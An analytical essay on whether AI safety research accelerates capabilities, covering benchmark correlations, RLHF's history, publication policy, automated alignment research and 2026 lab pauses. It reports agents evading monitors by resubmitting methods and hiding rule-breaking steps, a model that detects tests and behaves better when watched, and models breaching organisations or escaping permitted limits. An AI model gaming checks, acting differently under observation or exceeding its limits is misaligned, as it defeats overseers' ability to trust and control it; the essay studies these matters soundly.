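| Group | Scores that rise with capability | Scores that follow it weakly or fall |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% | – |
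| Machine ethics | ETHICS 82.2% | MACHIAVELLI −49.9%, sycophancy −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ Disambiguated 76.8%, Winogender 75.6% | BBQ Ambiguous −37.3%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, Discrim-Eval 33.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 81.2% | – |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA 77.7%, QuALITY 88.8% | – |
| Calibration | Brier score 95.5% | RMS calibration error 20.1% |
| Robustness of language models | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5%, AdvGLUE++ 45.8% | Human-written jailbreaks −31.4%, TAP −42.8%, GCG −28.4% |
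| Robustness of image models | ImageNet-A 97.9% | PGD −41.8% |
| Dangerous knowledge (WMDP) | – | Biology −87.5%, chemistry −81.1%, cybersecurity −86.0% |

For calibration and image models, the comparison is with accuracy on a standard test instead of the capabilities score.

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability, and several topics included both benchmarks that did and benchmarks that didn't. More capable models knew more about ethics, as the ETHICS result shows, but were more likely to flatter users by repeating their opinions. They handled altered text designed to fool older models better, but were no better at resisting jailbreaks. In models, as in people, knowing what is right seems to be different from doing it, though Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring.

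The Brier score can mislead as a measure of calibration because it also rewards accuracy. It averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.09 because it is more accurate. RMS calibration error measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, so both models score zero.

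The strongly negative results for dangerous knowledge come from a test of facts useful for making weapons or attacking computers. Wrong answers count as safer, so a more knowledgeable model scores worse. A model can therefore improve on truthfulness and ethics benchmarks while becoming more useful to criminals, and the total risk may rise.

Companies do misuse some of these benchmarks. Half the questions in BBQ, a bias test, don't give the model enough information to answer, so a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. The other half, called BBQ Disambiguated, includes the answer in the text, so it mostly tests reading. BBQ's creators included that half for comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has reported results from it as a measure of safety.

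### What the correlations can't show

A correlation across models doesn't show that a safety method is worthless. The 26 models differ in size, training data and much else, whereas a researcher testing a method can apply it to one model and compare the results before and after. Even the Brier score can be useful in such a test, because a method that doesn't change accuracy can lower the score only by improving calibration. Ren and colleagues accept this, but doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. Researchers studying corrupted images had measures that corrected for general ability, but later moved away from them.

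A safety property that improves with scale is still worth having, since users are better off if larger models repeat fewer falsehoods. Ren and colleagues' point is about how safety researchers should spend their time, because problems that shrink as models grow may not need their help. Their argument assumes that the trend continues and that the improvement comes soon enough to help current users, such as a hospital that uses a model this year.

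A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either. A test that gave each model a random score would have a correlation near zero, but it wouldn't measure safety. The sample of 26 models is also fairly small. Even if all the models were independent, an observed correlation of 40% could come from a true correlation anywhere between about zero and 70%. Several models belong to the same families, which makes the estimates even less certain.

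More recent studies support the general worry but show how easily particular results can change. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, models decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Models' scores on its usual measure, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation between MMLU scores and how often models correctly recognised harmless records was 0.85 after nine models, but fell to 0.16 as Wang and colleagues added more.

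Another problem with F1 on this benchmark is that a program calling every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results. A safety method that pushed a model towards always answering "unsafe" could therefore raise the model's score while making its judgement useless. A careful comparison with general ability would not reveal this, because the fault is in the safety measure.

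*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. Capability benchmarks tended to rank the models similarly, even when they were meant to measure different skills. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked them differently. One explanation is that researchers use a word such as "bias" for several properties.

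Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias, which fits the 2024 result. BBQ is often the only bias measure companies report for new commercial models. Neither 2026 study repeats Ren and colleagues' analysis exactly, but Desai and colleagues' results suggest that general ability is much easier to measure than safety. Anyone claiming that a method improved the balance should therefore use several safety benchmarks, chosen before seeing the results.

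### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, started as a safety project. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) says he first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's actions by their likely consequences, then train the model to do what they judged good. He expected simple versions to run into trouble eventually, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly.

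Most researchers Christiano talked to objected that human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they weren't interested in the deeper problems. He worked on RLHF to encourage people to solve those problems and make it easier for them to try. When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he thought it would be a valuable project. He considered using computer-generated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that feedback from real people would make a better demonstration. The first project worked surprisingly well.

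Language models took longer, and a prototype in mid-2017 wasn't promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who had come to OpenAI hoping to start with RLHF and go beyond it, set up a larger team in 2018. The team finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019, and had to build a lot of infrastructure for working with large language models to do it. Christiano later took over and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team then applied it to products, which led to InstructGPT. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

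That month, Christiano defended the research against people in the safety community who thought it had done more harm than good. He argued that it is difficult to work productively on harder alignment problems before building basic solutions, and that researchers learn more about how RLHF fails by building and studying it than by argument alone. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques. He also thought that RLHF mainly makes models more useful, without giving them the most directly dangerous abilities. He compared slowing AI down by keeping models bad at following instructions to opposing a simpler tax system so that people would hate taxes more.

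He believed the effect on the speed of AI progress was small, because training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF anyway. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

A critic whom Christiano calls Oliver disagreed strongly in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra research funding would have, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He said Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system.

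Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to its free chat interface and to people not having noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect. He also thought someone else would probably have used RLHF. John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and Christiano thought that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, would have done "this or something else equally good". Oliver replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI.

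Once Oliver and Christiano compared numbers, their views were closer than they had seemed. Oliver guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that an increase of that size could bring AGI one or two weeks closer, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Oliver thought the harm was greater, because more of this money would go directly towards AGI and because there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. These are all guesses, since there is no way to test what would have happened without RLHF in 2022.

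Commenters looked for natural experiments. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that people rated highly, and had used full RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest, and another commenter found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation than the older version. But the newer model may also have had different training data. Oliver cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney and notorious for its aggressive replies, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, but this relied on someone's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter mentioned Character.AI, whose popular chatbots seemed to depend mostly on imitation and prompting, though they may have used RLHF too.

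One commenter thought Christiano's defence was self-defeating. If other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made little difference, and if they wouldn't have, it made AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened anyway, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. This is a good reply, but the point about timing applies to the harms too. Developing RLHF a year early would give safety researchers an extra year to study its failures and companies an extra year to sell the results.

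Christiano's original project was clearly safety research if we classify work by its purpose, while a team that uses RLHF to make a chatbot more popular is doing capabilities research with the same method. If we classify by topic, all of it is alignment. The classification is less certain if we go by measured effects. InstructGPT's users got answers they liked far better from a much smaller model, but Hendrycks and Mazeika had already used this kind of training as an example of a predictable capabilities externality, because people prefer smarter models. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for preference benchmarks, which supports that view. And if Oliver is right, the largest effect came through investment, which comparing two models' scores would not measure at all.

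Christiano doesn't think every improvement to RLHF counts as alignment research. He wants researchers to explain which important failure their work addresses. He would count work on getting correct answers from a model when people can't easily check them. This suggests judging each RLHF project separately, since the technique is too broad to belong to either field.

### Interpretability and capability evaluation

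Interpretability is easier to classify by purpose than by effect. Ren and colleagues left it out of their analysis because it had no well-established benchmarks. Understanding a model doesn't change its scores unless somebody uses that knowledge. Zou and colleagues' method can help people catch a lying model, and it also raised a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA. A developer could use a better understanding of a model's mistakes to fix dangerous behaviour or to make a more competitive product.

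Capability evaluations don't change the model either, but they can give developers a target. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and attract many researchers to them. This applies to reasoning as much as to safety. GPQA, for example, is a set of very difficult science questions. Its creators hoped it would help researchers learn to supervise AI systems that know more than people do, but Ren and colleagues found that it behaved like any other capability benchmark, and Wang and colleagues used it as one.

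Tests of dangerous knowledge are less likely to become targets in this way, because few companies want to advertise that their model knows a lot about biological weapons. Developers can still use the results to see whether a model has improved at biology or programming in general. Whether an evaluation mainly serves safety depends largely on who sees the results and whether a bad result can stop a release.

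## Should safety research be kept separate from capabilities research?

Safety research should be kept only partly separate from capabilities research. Safety researchers have good reason to refuse projects that aim to advance the most capable AI systems, and to think carefully before they publish a method that would help others do so. But a rule against all safety research that also advances capabilities would probably do more harm by preventing useful safety work than good by slowing AI progress. The answer may change as AI systems take over more of the research, because the same AI agents can do either kind.

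Safety researchers decide which projects to take on, what to publish, and whether to share a team with people who make models more capable. They can keep safety and capabilities research more strictly separate in some of these decisions than in others. For example, someone can work inside a frontier lab and publish everything, but refuse to help train bigger models.

### Which projects to refuse

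In May 2023 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, asked people to stop advancing the frontier of AI capabilities, which he called "highly anti-social". He thinks that people must build AGI eventually, but that everyone will die if they build it before they understand what they are doing. He was addressing people who advance the frontier for its own sake, not alignment researchers who reluctantly speed up capabilities as a side effect, though he thought some of those researchers misjudged the tradeoff. He suggested instead working out why modern AI systems perform so well, together with people at other organisations who promise not to use the findings to advance the frontier.

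One reader objected that nobody would think the request applied to them, since almost anyone at a lab can describe their work as alignment with regrettable side effects. Someone else pointed out that many people consider faster progress a benefit and don't need an excuse. The exemption is still a weakness, because it relies on researchers to judge their own motives.

Another reader, who couldn't find a job in safety, asked whether it would be wrong to build web pages for OpenAI or work for a hedge fund that invests in AI. One person advised making products with existing models but avoiding even routine engineering for a company that advances the frontier. The same reasoning might also rule out safety research at that company, since it too makes the company's products easier to sell.

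Some critics accept that conclusion and object to much of today's safety research. They argue that it gives companies free help fixing faults that would otherwise stop them from selling their models. Suppose a company will release a system if it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is below 5%, although a limit that took everyone's interests into account would be 0.1%. At first the chance is 20%, so the company holds the system back. Safety researchers then lower the chance to 4%, the company releases the system, and the public faces a 4% risk that it didn't face before.

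If the company would have released the system at 20% anyway, the same research cuts the public's risk by four-fifths. The argument therefore depends on how willing companies are to wait. Better safeguards did allow OpenAI to release GPT-6 Astra after its delays. But competition gave it strong reasons not to wait forever, so it's far from obvious that less safety research would have kept the model off the market.

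### What to publish

MIRI tried an unusually strict publication policy. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI was working on basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful optimiser at a chosen task, and couldn't predict where the answers would lead. It thought alignment theory might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds in place of single numbers so that users know how large an error could be. This makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster, and in that case researchers should spread alignment theory as widely as possible. But it might be more like probability theory, which can't itself recognise a cat in a photograph but helped people invent the machine-learning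 methods that can. Publishing it could then eventually speed up AI.

Secrecy also affected how MIRI's researchers thought. Many had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers later, before releasing it more widely.

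MIRI admitted that the policy had major drawbacks. It expected more trouble with recruiting and fundraising, less feedback from visitors and outside researchers, and fewer chances to help other people with their work. The lost feedback may be the most serious drawback, since a group that works on confusing questions without outside readers can stay wrong for a long time.

Another argument for publishing is numerical. Suppose ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and they are all equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities research would speed up by 10% at most. If they all stopped publishing and this halved their productivity, safety research would slow down by 50%. The 50% is a guess, and the argument fails if a few safety researchers have ideas that are unusually valuable to the labs. But it shows that safety research would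 have to speed up capabilities substantially before secrecy was worthwhile for the field as a whole.

MIRI thought its worry about advancing capabilities mattered less if AGI was close, because abstract theory would have no time to influence capabilities research. But a company can adopt a practical method, such as a better training technique, within weeks, so researchers who expect AGI soon still have reason to be careful with such methods.

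Researchers can also compromise, for example by describing a dangerous failure without explaining how to reproduce it, or by sharing a method with a few trusted groups before everyone else. But a result may not stay private for long, because employees can leave for a frontier lab and take what they know with them.

### The case for working together

Some safety methods don't work at all until models are capable enough. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says he had expected methods such as debate between AI systems to start working on a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. This supports testing on the largest models available. He also sees it as an argument against his own early work, because researchers could have spent those years on methods that suited small models while they waited for bigger ones.

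*Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* goes further and defends capabilities research as a way to learn what AGI will look like. A commenter there illustrates the trade with made-up numbers. People could have ten years to work on safety, with the right kind of AI to study only in the last two, or six years with the right kind of AI throughout. If a year without such systems is worth *a* and a year with them is worth *b*, the shorter period is better when:

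6*b* > 8*a* + 2*b*, which means *b* > 2*a*

So researchers would need to achieve more than twice as much per year once they had the right systems. That was easier to believe before GPT-3 than it is now, because researchers already have misbehaving models to study.

Other commenters doubted that more capabilities research today would give anyone more time at the important stage. It might bring every later stage forward, in which case safety researchers would just lose years. Another complaint was that most capabilities researchers don't try to understand their models, and move on once they see that a design works surprisingly well. An engineer who wants to understand an engine fills it with sensors, and few people were doing the equivalent for AI.

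Commercial developers are also more likely to adopt safety methods that improve their products. A strict rule against safety research that advances capabilities would steer researchers towards methods like adversarial training for image classifiers, which companies have little reason to use unless the law requires it.

People disagree for similar reasons about whether safety and capabilities researchers should share teams. In one thought experiment, the fifth of capabilities researchers who worry most about alignment all leave for safety work. The person who proposed it guessed that AI progress would slow by only 5% to 10%, because extra researchers bring diminishing returns and much of the progress comes from computing power. The remaining researchers would take safety less seriously and have no worried colleagues nearby to object to a reckless experiment. But even that slowdown would delay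 AI by six months to a year over a decade, which many safety researchers would consider a good reason to leave.

### How much does safety research speed up AI?

Christiano and Dan Hendrycks argued about the size of the side effect in January 2023, in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. Altman had said that progress on capabilities helped make AI safer, and vice versa. Christiano partly disagreed, saying that what matters is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of ability, and that reaching that level sooner doesn't help. But he thought it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work that also advances capabilities.

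He estimated that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He started from a guess that 10% more capabilities researchers might speed up progress by 3%, since researchers duplicate one another's work and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers should have a smaller effect because they aren't trying to speed up progress.

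If progress that would have taken T years speeds up by a fraction s, the time lost is T − T/(1 + s). The table applies this to Christiano's figures and to a pessimistic case in which 10% more people produce 10% more progress.

| Speed-up | Ten years to go | Five years to go | Two years to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Christiano's upper limit for safety research) | 36 days | 18 days | 7 days |
| 3% (his guess for as many people doing capabilities research) | 106 days | 53 days | 21 days |
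| 10% (pessimistic case) | 332 days | 166 days | 66 days |

Over ten years, then, the whole field of safety research would bring powerful AI about five weeks closer. If the field had 1,000 people, each person would account for less than an hour of that.

Losing five weeks is acceptable if avoiding the loss would set safety research back by more than five weeks' worth of work. If every week is equally productive, a strict rule against externalities helps only if it slows safety research by less than about 1%. A rule that stopped people from working on robustness or human feedback would surely slow it by more. Weeks near the end may be more valuable, because more people will be working on safety by then and they will have better models to study. If the last five weeks were ten times as productive as the others, the rule would help if it slowed safety research by less than about 9%, which is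 more realistic but still demanding.

Hendrycks, who had co-written the checklist for safety papers the year before, answered that minimal externalities should still be the rule. He agreed that the aim is to improve the balance between safety and capabilities. But he didn't trust researchers to estimate that balance for their own projects, because they face competition and large rewards for building impressive models, and people are good at finding reasons to do what they already want. Courts do better with a rule against judges deciding relatives' cases, even though a judge might decide one fairly. Hendrycks thought a measurable rule would matter even more as the field grew.

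Christiano preferred to weigh the amounts, roughly like this:

value of a project = safety progress − X × speed-up in capabilities

Christiano compared a project that produces one unit of safety progress and no speed-up with one that produces ten units of safety progress and one of speed-up. Hendrycks's rule favours the first project, but the second is better if the harm from one unit of speed-up is less than the benefit of nine units of safety progress. Christiano also complained that he hadn't seen reasonable estimates from people who put so much emphasis on externalities.

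Some of the dispute was over the meaning of "capabilities". Christiano pointed out that companies can sell a robust or honest model more easily, so work on those qualities has externalities too. Hendrycks used the word to mean general abilities such as planning, reasoning and efficiency. He accepted that safer products could attract investment, but thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly.

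Hendrycks is probably right about bias, and Christiano is probably right about the drawbacks of a strict rule. One way to address both concerns is to allow a project with a noticeable externality if its researchers can justify it to someone with no stake in the result. The two also agreed more than their argument suggests, since Christiano had much more sympathy for a narrower rule against building bigger models early just to study their safety problems. The speed-up from doing so is larger because it is deliberate, and researchers can usually do the same safety work later, when the models exist anyway. Soares's request would rule out the same projects.

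### When one idea breaks the average

Christiano's 1% estimate is based on the number of researchers, but a few researchers have far more influence than the rest. He thinks his own early work at OpenAI sped up AI by a few days, or a few tenths of a percent over that period, and guesses that this put him among the 100 people who sped up AI the most, though not the top ten. Three or four people with that much influence would account for the whole 1% that he allows for a tenth of the field. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because the field was much smaller then and his guess about himself includes early work on training language models, but they do show that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one project.

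ChatGPT is a more dramatic example. Oliver, who argued with Christiano about RLHF, thought it had brought AGI eight to 16 weeks closer, while Christiano estimated one to four. If Oliver is right, ChatGPT alone exceeded the field's five-week allowance for a decade. Christiano blames the way OpenAI released ChatGPT more than the research behind it. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting attention, even though it believed a public demonstration would help it raise money.

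*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* disputes Christiano's assumption that other people would soon have developed the same ideas. Markets find every good idea only when competition is heavy. Before ChatGPT, machine learning had few cutting-edge researchers and little commercial pressure, so even an easy idea could have gone unused for some time. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher today is less likely to introduce an idea that would otherwise have gone unused, because every lab is searching for anything that improves its models.

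Christiano thinks that people who cared about safety sped up AI mainly by deliberately helping to train GPT-3. Two of Anthropic's founders have said that OpenAI's work on scaling up models took place within its safety team, because they thought that forecasting AI progress would get people to take safety seriously. A rule about accidental side effects might have done little to stop this, since the team believed that its main project served safety. Soares's request not to push the frontier would have applied more directly.

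Interpretability is the safety field that people most often expect to produce the next unexpected capabilities advance, because engineers can usually improve a machine once they can see what it is doing. In 2023 Hendrycks couldn't name any leading model that owed its accuracy to interpretability research. In another discussion, someone suggested Hyena, a design meant to let models handle much longer texts, as a possible example because its creators cited interpretability papers. The citations don't show that those papers were decisive, but a harmful insight would spread in roughly this way. Extra caution makes most sense for an idea that is easy to copy, works on almost any model and isn't already close to being discovered elsewhere.

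### When AI systems do the research

All these estimates assume that people do the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) noted that AI models already contribute to developing their successors, and asked whether they could help alignment researchers as much.

A study that August had partly encouraging results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received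 a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, for example, shares of 64% and 25% give √(0.64 × 0.25), or 40%. If a method makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing one narrow version of the fault.

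For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark they had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

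The comparison favored the agents, because the humans submitted one idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores. But running five agents for the full 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, cost $960, not counting the chips they trained on, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

The monitors caught cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The study disqualified any method that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but not methods that made it better, so an agent could have produced a large capabilities externality without penalty.

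One objection to automating alignment research is that it takes the same abilities as automating capabilities research. Agents in both fields have to read papers, write code, run experiments and learn from the results. Someone could replace the deception benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study with mathematics benchmarks and set the same agents to work on capabilities. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so others can try this. But frontier labs probably have similar tools already, in which case publishing the code helps safety researchers outside the labs more than it helps the labs.

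Capabilities research may even be easier to automate than alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want. They train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system will misbehave in the real world, but they can't safely release it to find out, so they have to interpret indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults with good benchmarks, so their success provides little evidence about this harder work.

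Suppose AI agents make capabilities research ten times faster and safety research only three times faster. By the time models reach any given level of ability, researchers will have done 30% as much safety work as they would have without the agents. If both kinds of research go ten times faster, the amount of safety work stays the same, but governments have a tenth of the time to respond.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, also worry that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training agents to produce work people approve of removes the mistakes people notice, so the ones left are mostly those they don't. Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots. If five independent tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, all five will miss it in about one case in 3,000. If the tests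 share the same flaw, all five could miss it in one case in five, and a safety report with five good results would look equally reassuring either way.

Automation also changes how a lab could keep safety and capabilities research apart. A person needs months to change fields, but a lab can move thousands of AI agents from safety to capabilities by giving them new instructions. Separation then depends less on having different teams and careers and more on how the lab allocates computing power and access to new models. A lab could reserve a fixed share of its computing power for safety, or let safety researchers use each new model first, as Anthropic does during its 14-day waiting period. Outside evaluators can check how a lab divides its computing power more easily than they can check anyone's motives, but they would still need to agree with the lab on which experiments count as safety research.

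## Are safety researchers distant from risky capabilities, and best placed to make AI safe?

Many safety researchers work closely with risky capabilities, and some of their tests have led to real attacks. Those inside frontier labs have the best access to the newest models, and their companies have sometimes held models back. But these researchers also help the companies build more capable AI, and nobody has shown that the good they do outweighs any harm from speeding up AI development.

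### Who works close to the newest models?

A safety researcher's access to models depends mostly on their employer. Staff at a frontier lab can study a model months before its release and change how the company trains it. Government institutes test some models before release. University researchers and most non-profits have to use models that are already public. They can fully examine the inner workings only of open-weight models, which AISI found to be several months behind frontier models at hacking.

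The people in each group are hard to count without an agreed definition of a safety researcher. More than half the people who wrote the 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning worked at frontier labs, but that subject would naturally attract people with access to those labs' models.

Researchers outside AI companies may be further behind the most capable models than they realise. METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic's research from August to October 2026 and learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The estimate comes from interviews and informal polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Still, anyone who studied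 the public version of Claude that autumn was studying a less capable model than Anthropic had internally.

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have to work closely with those abilities. They have to get the model to use them, often with its safeguards off and sometimes with internet access, so the job requires skill at getting a model to do things like hacking.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic described deliberately training traits such as deception into small models in order to study them. It warned that this means "eliciting the very capacities that we consider dangerous" and said it had no plans to do it with models able to cause serious harm. Testing whether a model can hack doesn't involve training it to be malicious, but testers need to use the strongest models, because a weak model's failure doesn't show that a stronger one would fail.

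The attack on Hugging Face, the breaches by Anthropic's models and the incidents at AISI all happened during safety tests. Safety testing therefore directly caused harm in 2026, although without it developers might have discovered the same behaviour only after customers had the models. Researchers who work on alignment theory without running models are still far from these risks.

### The argument for working at the frontier

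*Core views on AI safety* is the best-known defence of building frontier AI for the sake of safety. The argument works only if powerful AI will probably arrive soon whether or not Anthropic builds it, a premise Anthropic only implies. The company wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for what it expected to happen. It also thought nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave well.

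Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers need large models to solve that problem:

1. Some of the most serious faults may appear only in systems close to human ability.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles so that people have to rate fewer of them, is one example.
3. Researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow.
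4. If future models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

Much of this work requires more than an ordinary customer's access, because researchers who study a model's internal activity or change its training need the model itself. Anthropic concluded that the world needed an organisation that could work with large models and also prioritised safety.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* gives an example of what that access can achieve. In 2025, AISI, Apollo Research and Anthropic all found that this model was much better than earlier ones at noticing tests, and it seemed to behave better when it noticed. Anthropic's researchers could look inside the model, which an outsider who could only send it messages could not do, so they were able to find the activity associated with fake or suspicious situations and suppress it. The model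 then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

The weakness of this argument is that it can justify almost any capabilities research as necessary for safety. *The Checklist*, a plan for Anthropic's safety work, says this work depends largely on access to frontier technology. It therefore treats a failed training run, or a missed advance in methods, as a threat to safety. This conclusion follows from the argument, but it gives Anthropic a safety reason to keep up with its rivals in everything.

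In 2026 Amodei put more weight on a second benefit, which he calls the "Race to the Top". By showing that careful practices are possible, a company can push its rivals to copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies soon become much more interested in those practices. He stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

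Amodei says the strategy works better for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He adds in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still pull others upwards, but less strongly. Zvi Mowshowitz (Thezvi) takes the acceleration as a reason not to lead. He thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards its safety practices, which is a bad trade if those practices are "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what matters in hiring.

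The premise that AI is coming anyway can also become partly self-fulfilling, since developers who would hold back if their rivals did may build it because they expect their rivals to build it. The premise is much stronger if plenty of careless developers would have built it just as fast, but it is hard to know whether they would have.

Incentives are another problem. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core views*, Matuschak complains that the company never discusses them, even though its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to speed up. He also asks why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. The Race to the Top partly answers that question, but his concern about incentives has become more pressing now that Anthropic also has public shareholders.

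Anthropic planned to gather evidence and push for a halt if safety turned out to be nearly impossible. It thought the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should assume that safety could be nearly impossible until it had good evidence otherwise. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post about Anthropic, treats this plan as a commitment and argues that people should now regard the company as an ordinary lab racing to improve capabilities. Thezvi complains that Amodei promises to stop if AI can't be built safely but doesn't explain how he would find out in time.

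### What have safety-minded insiders achieved?

Safety researchers' clearest success is that companies use their methods, such as RLHF. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic still wants its models to behave consistently in line with its constitution. Methods like RLHF also made the products easier to sell, so their adoption is weak evidence that companies will accept safety measures that cost them money.

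Insiders also helped to make written safety policies normal. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic claimed that its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of its kind, and noted that more than 16 frontier companies had since committed to follow safety plans. This is what we would expect from the Race to the Top. But the companies made their commitments ahead of an international summit, so governments probably deserve some of the credit. A company can also publish a plan without following it.

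The record on disclosure is mixed. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, and disclosed another case in September. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. But Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Reuters found OpenAI had kept quiet about a swarm of agents that took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board. California has since sued OpenAI. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court has yet to rule on that allegation.

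The companies' pauses and delays are better evidence, because they cost something:

| Company | Date | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | August | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Outside hacking tests and its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
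| OpenAI | By 25 September | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Announced 30 November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and the Associated Press reported the September one. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests.

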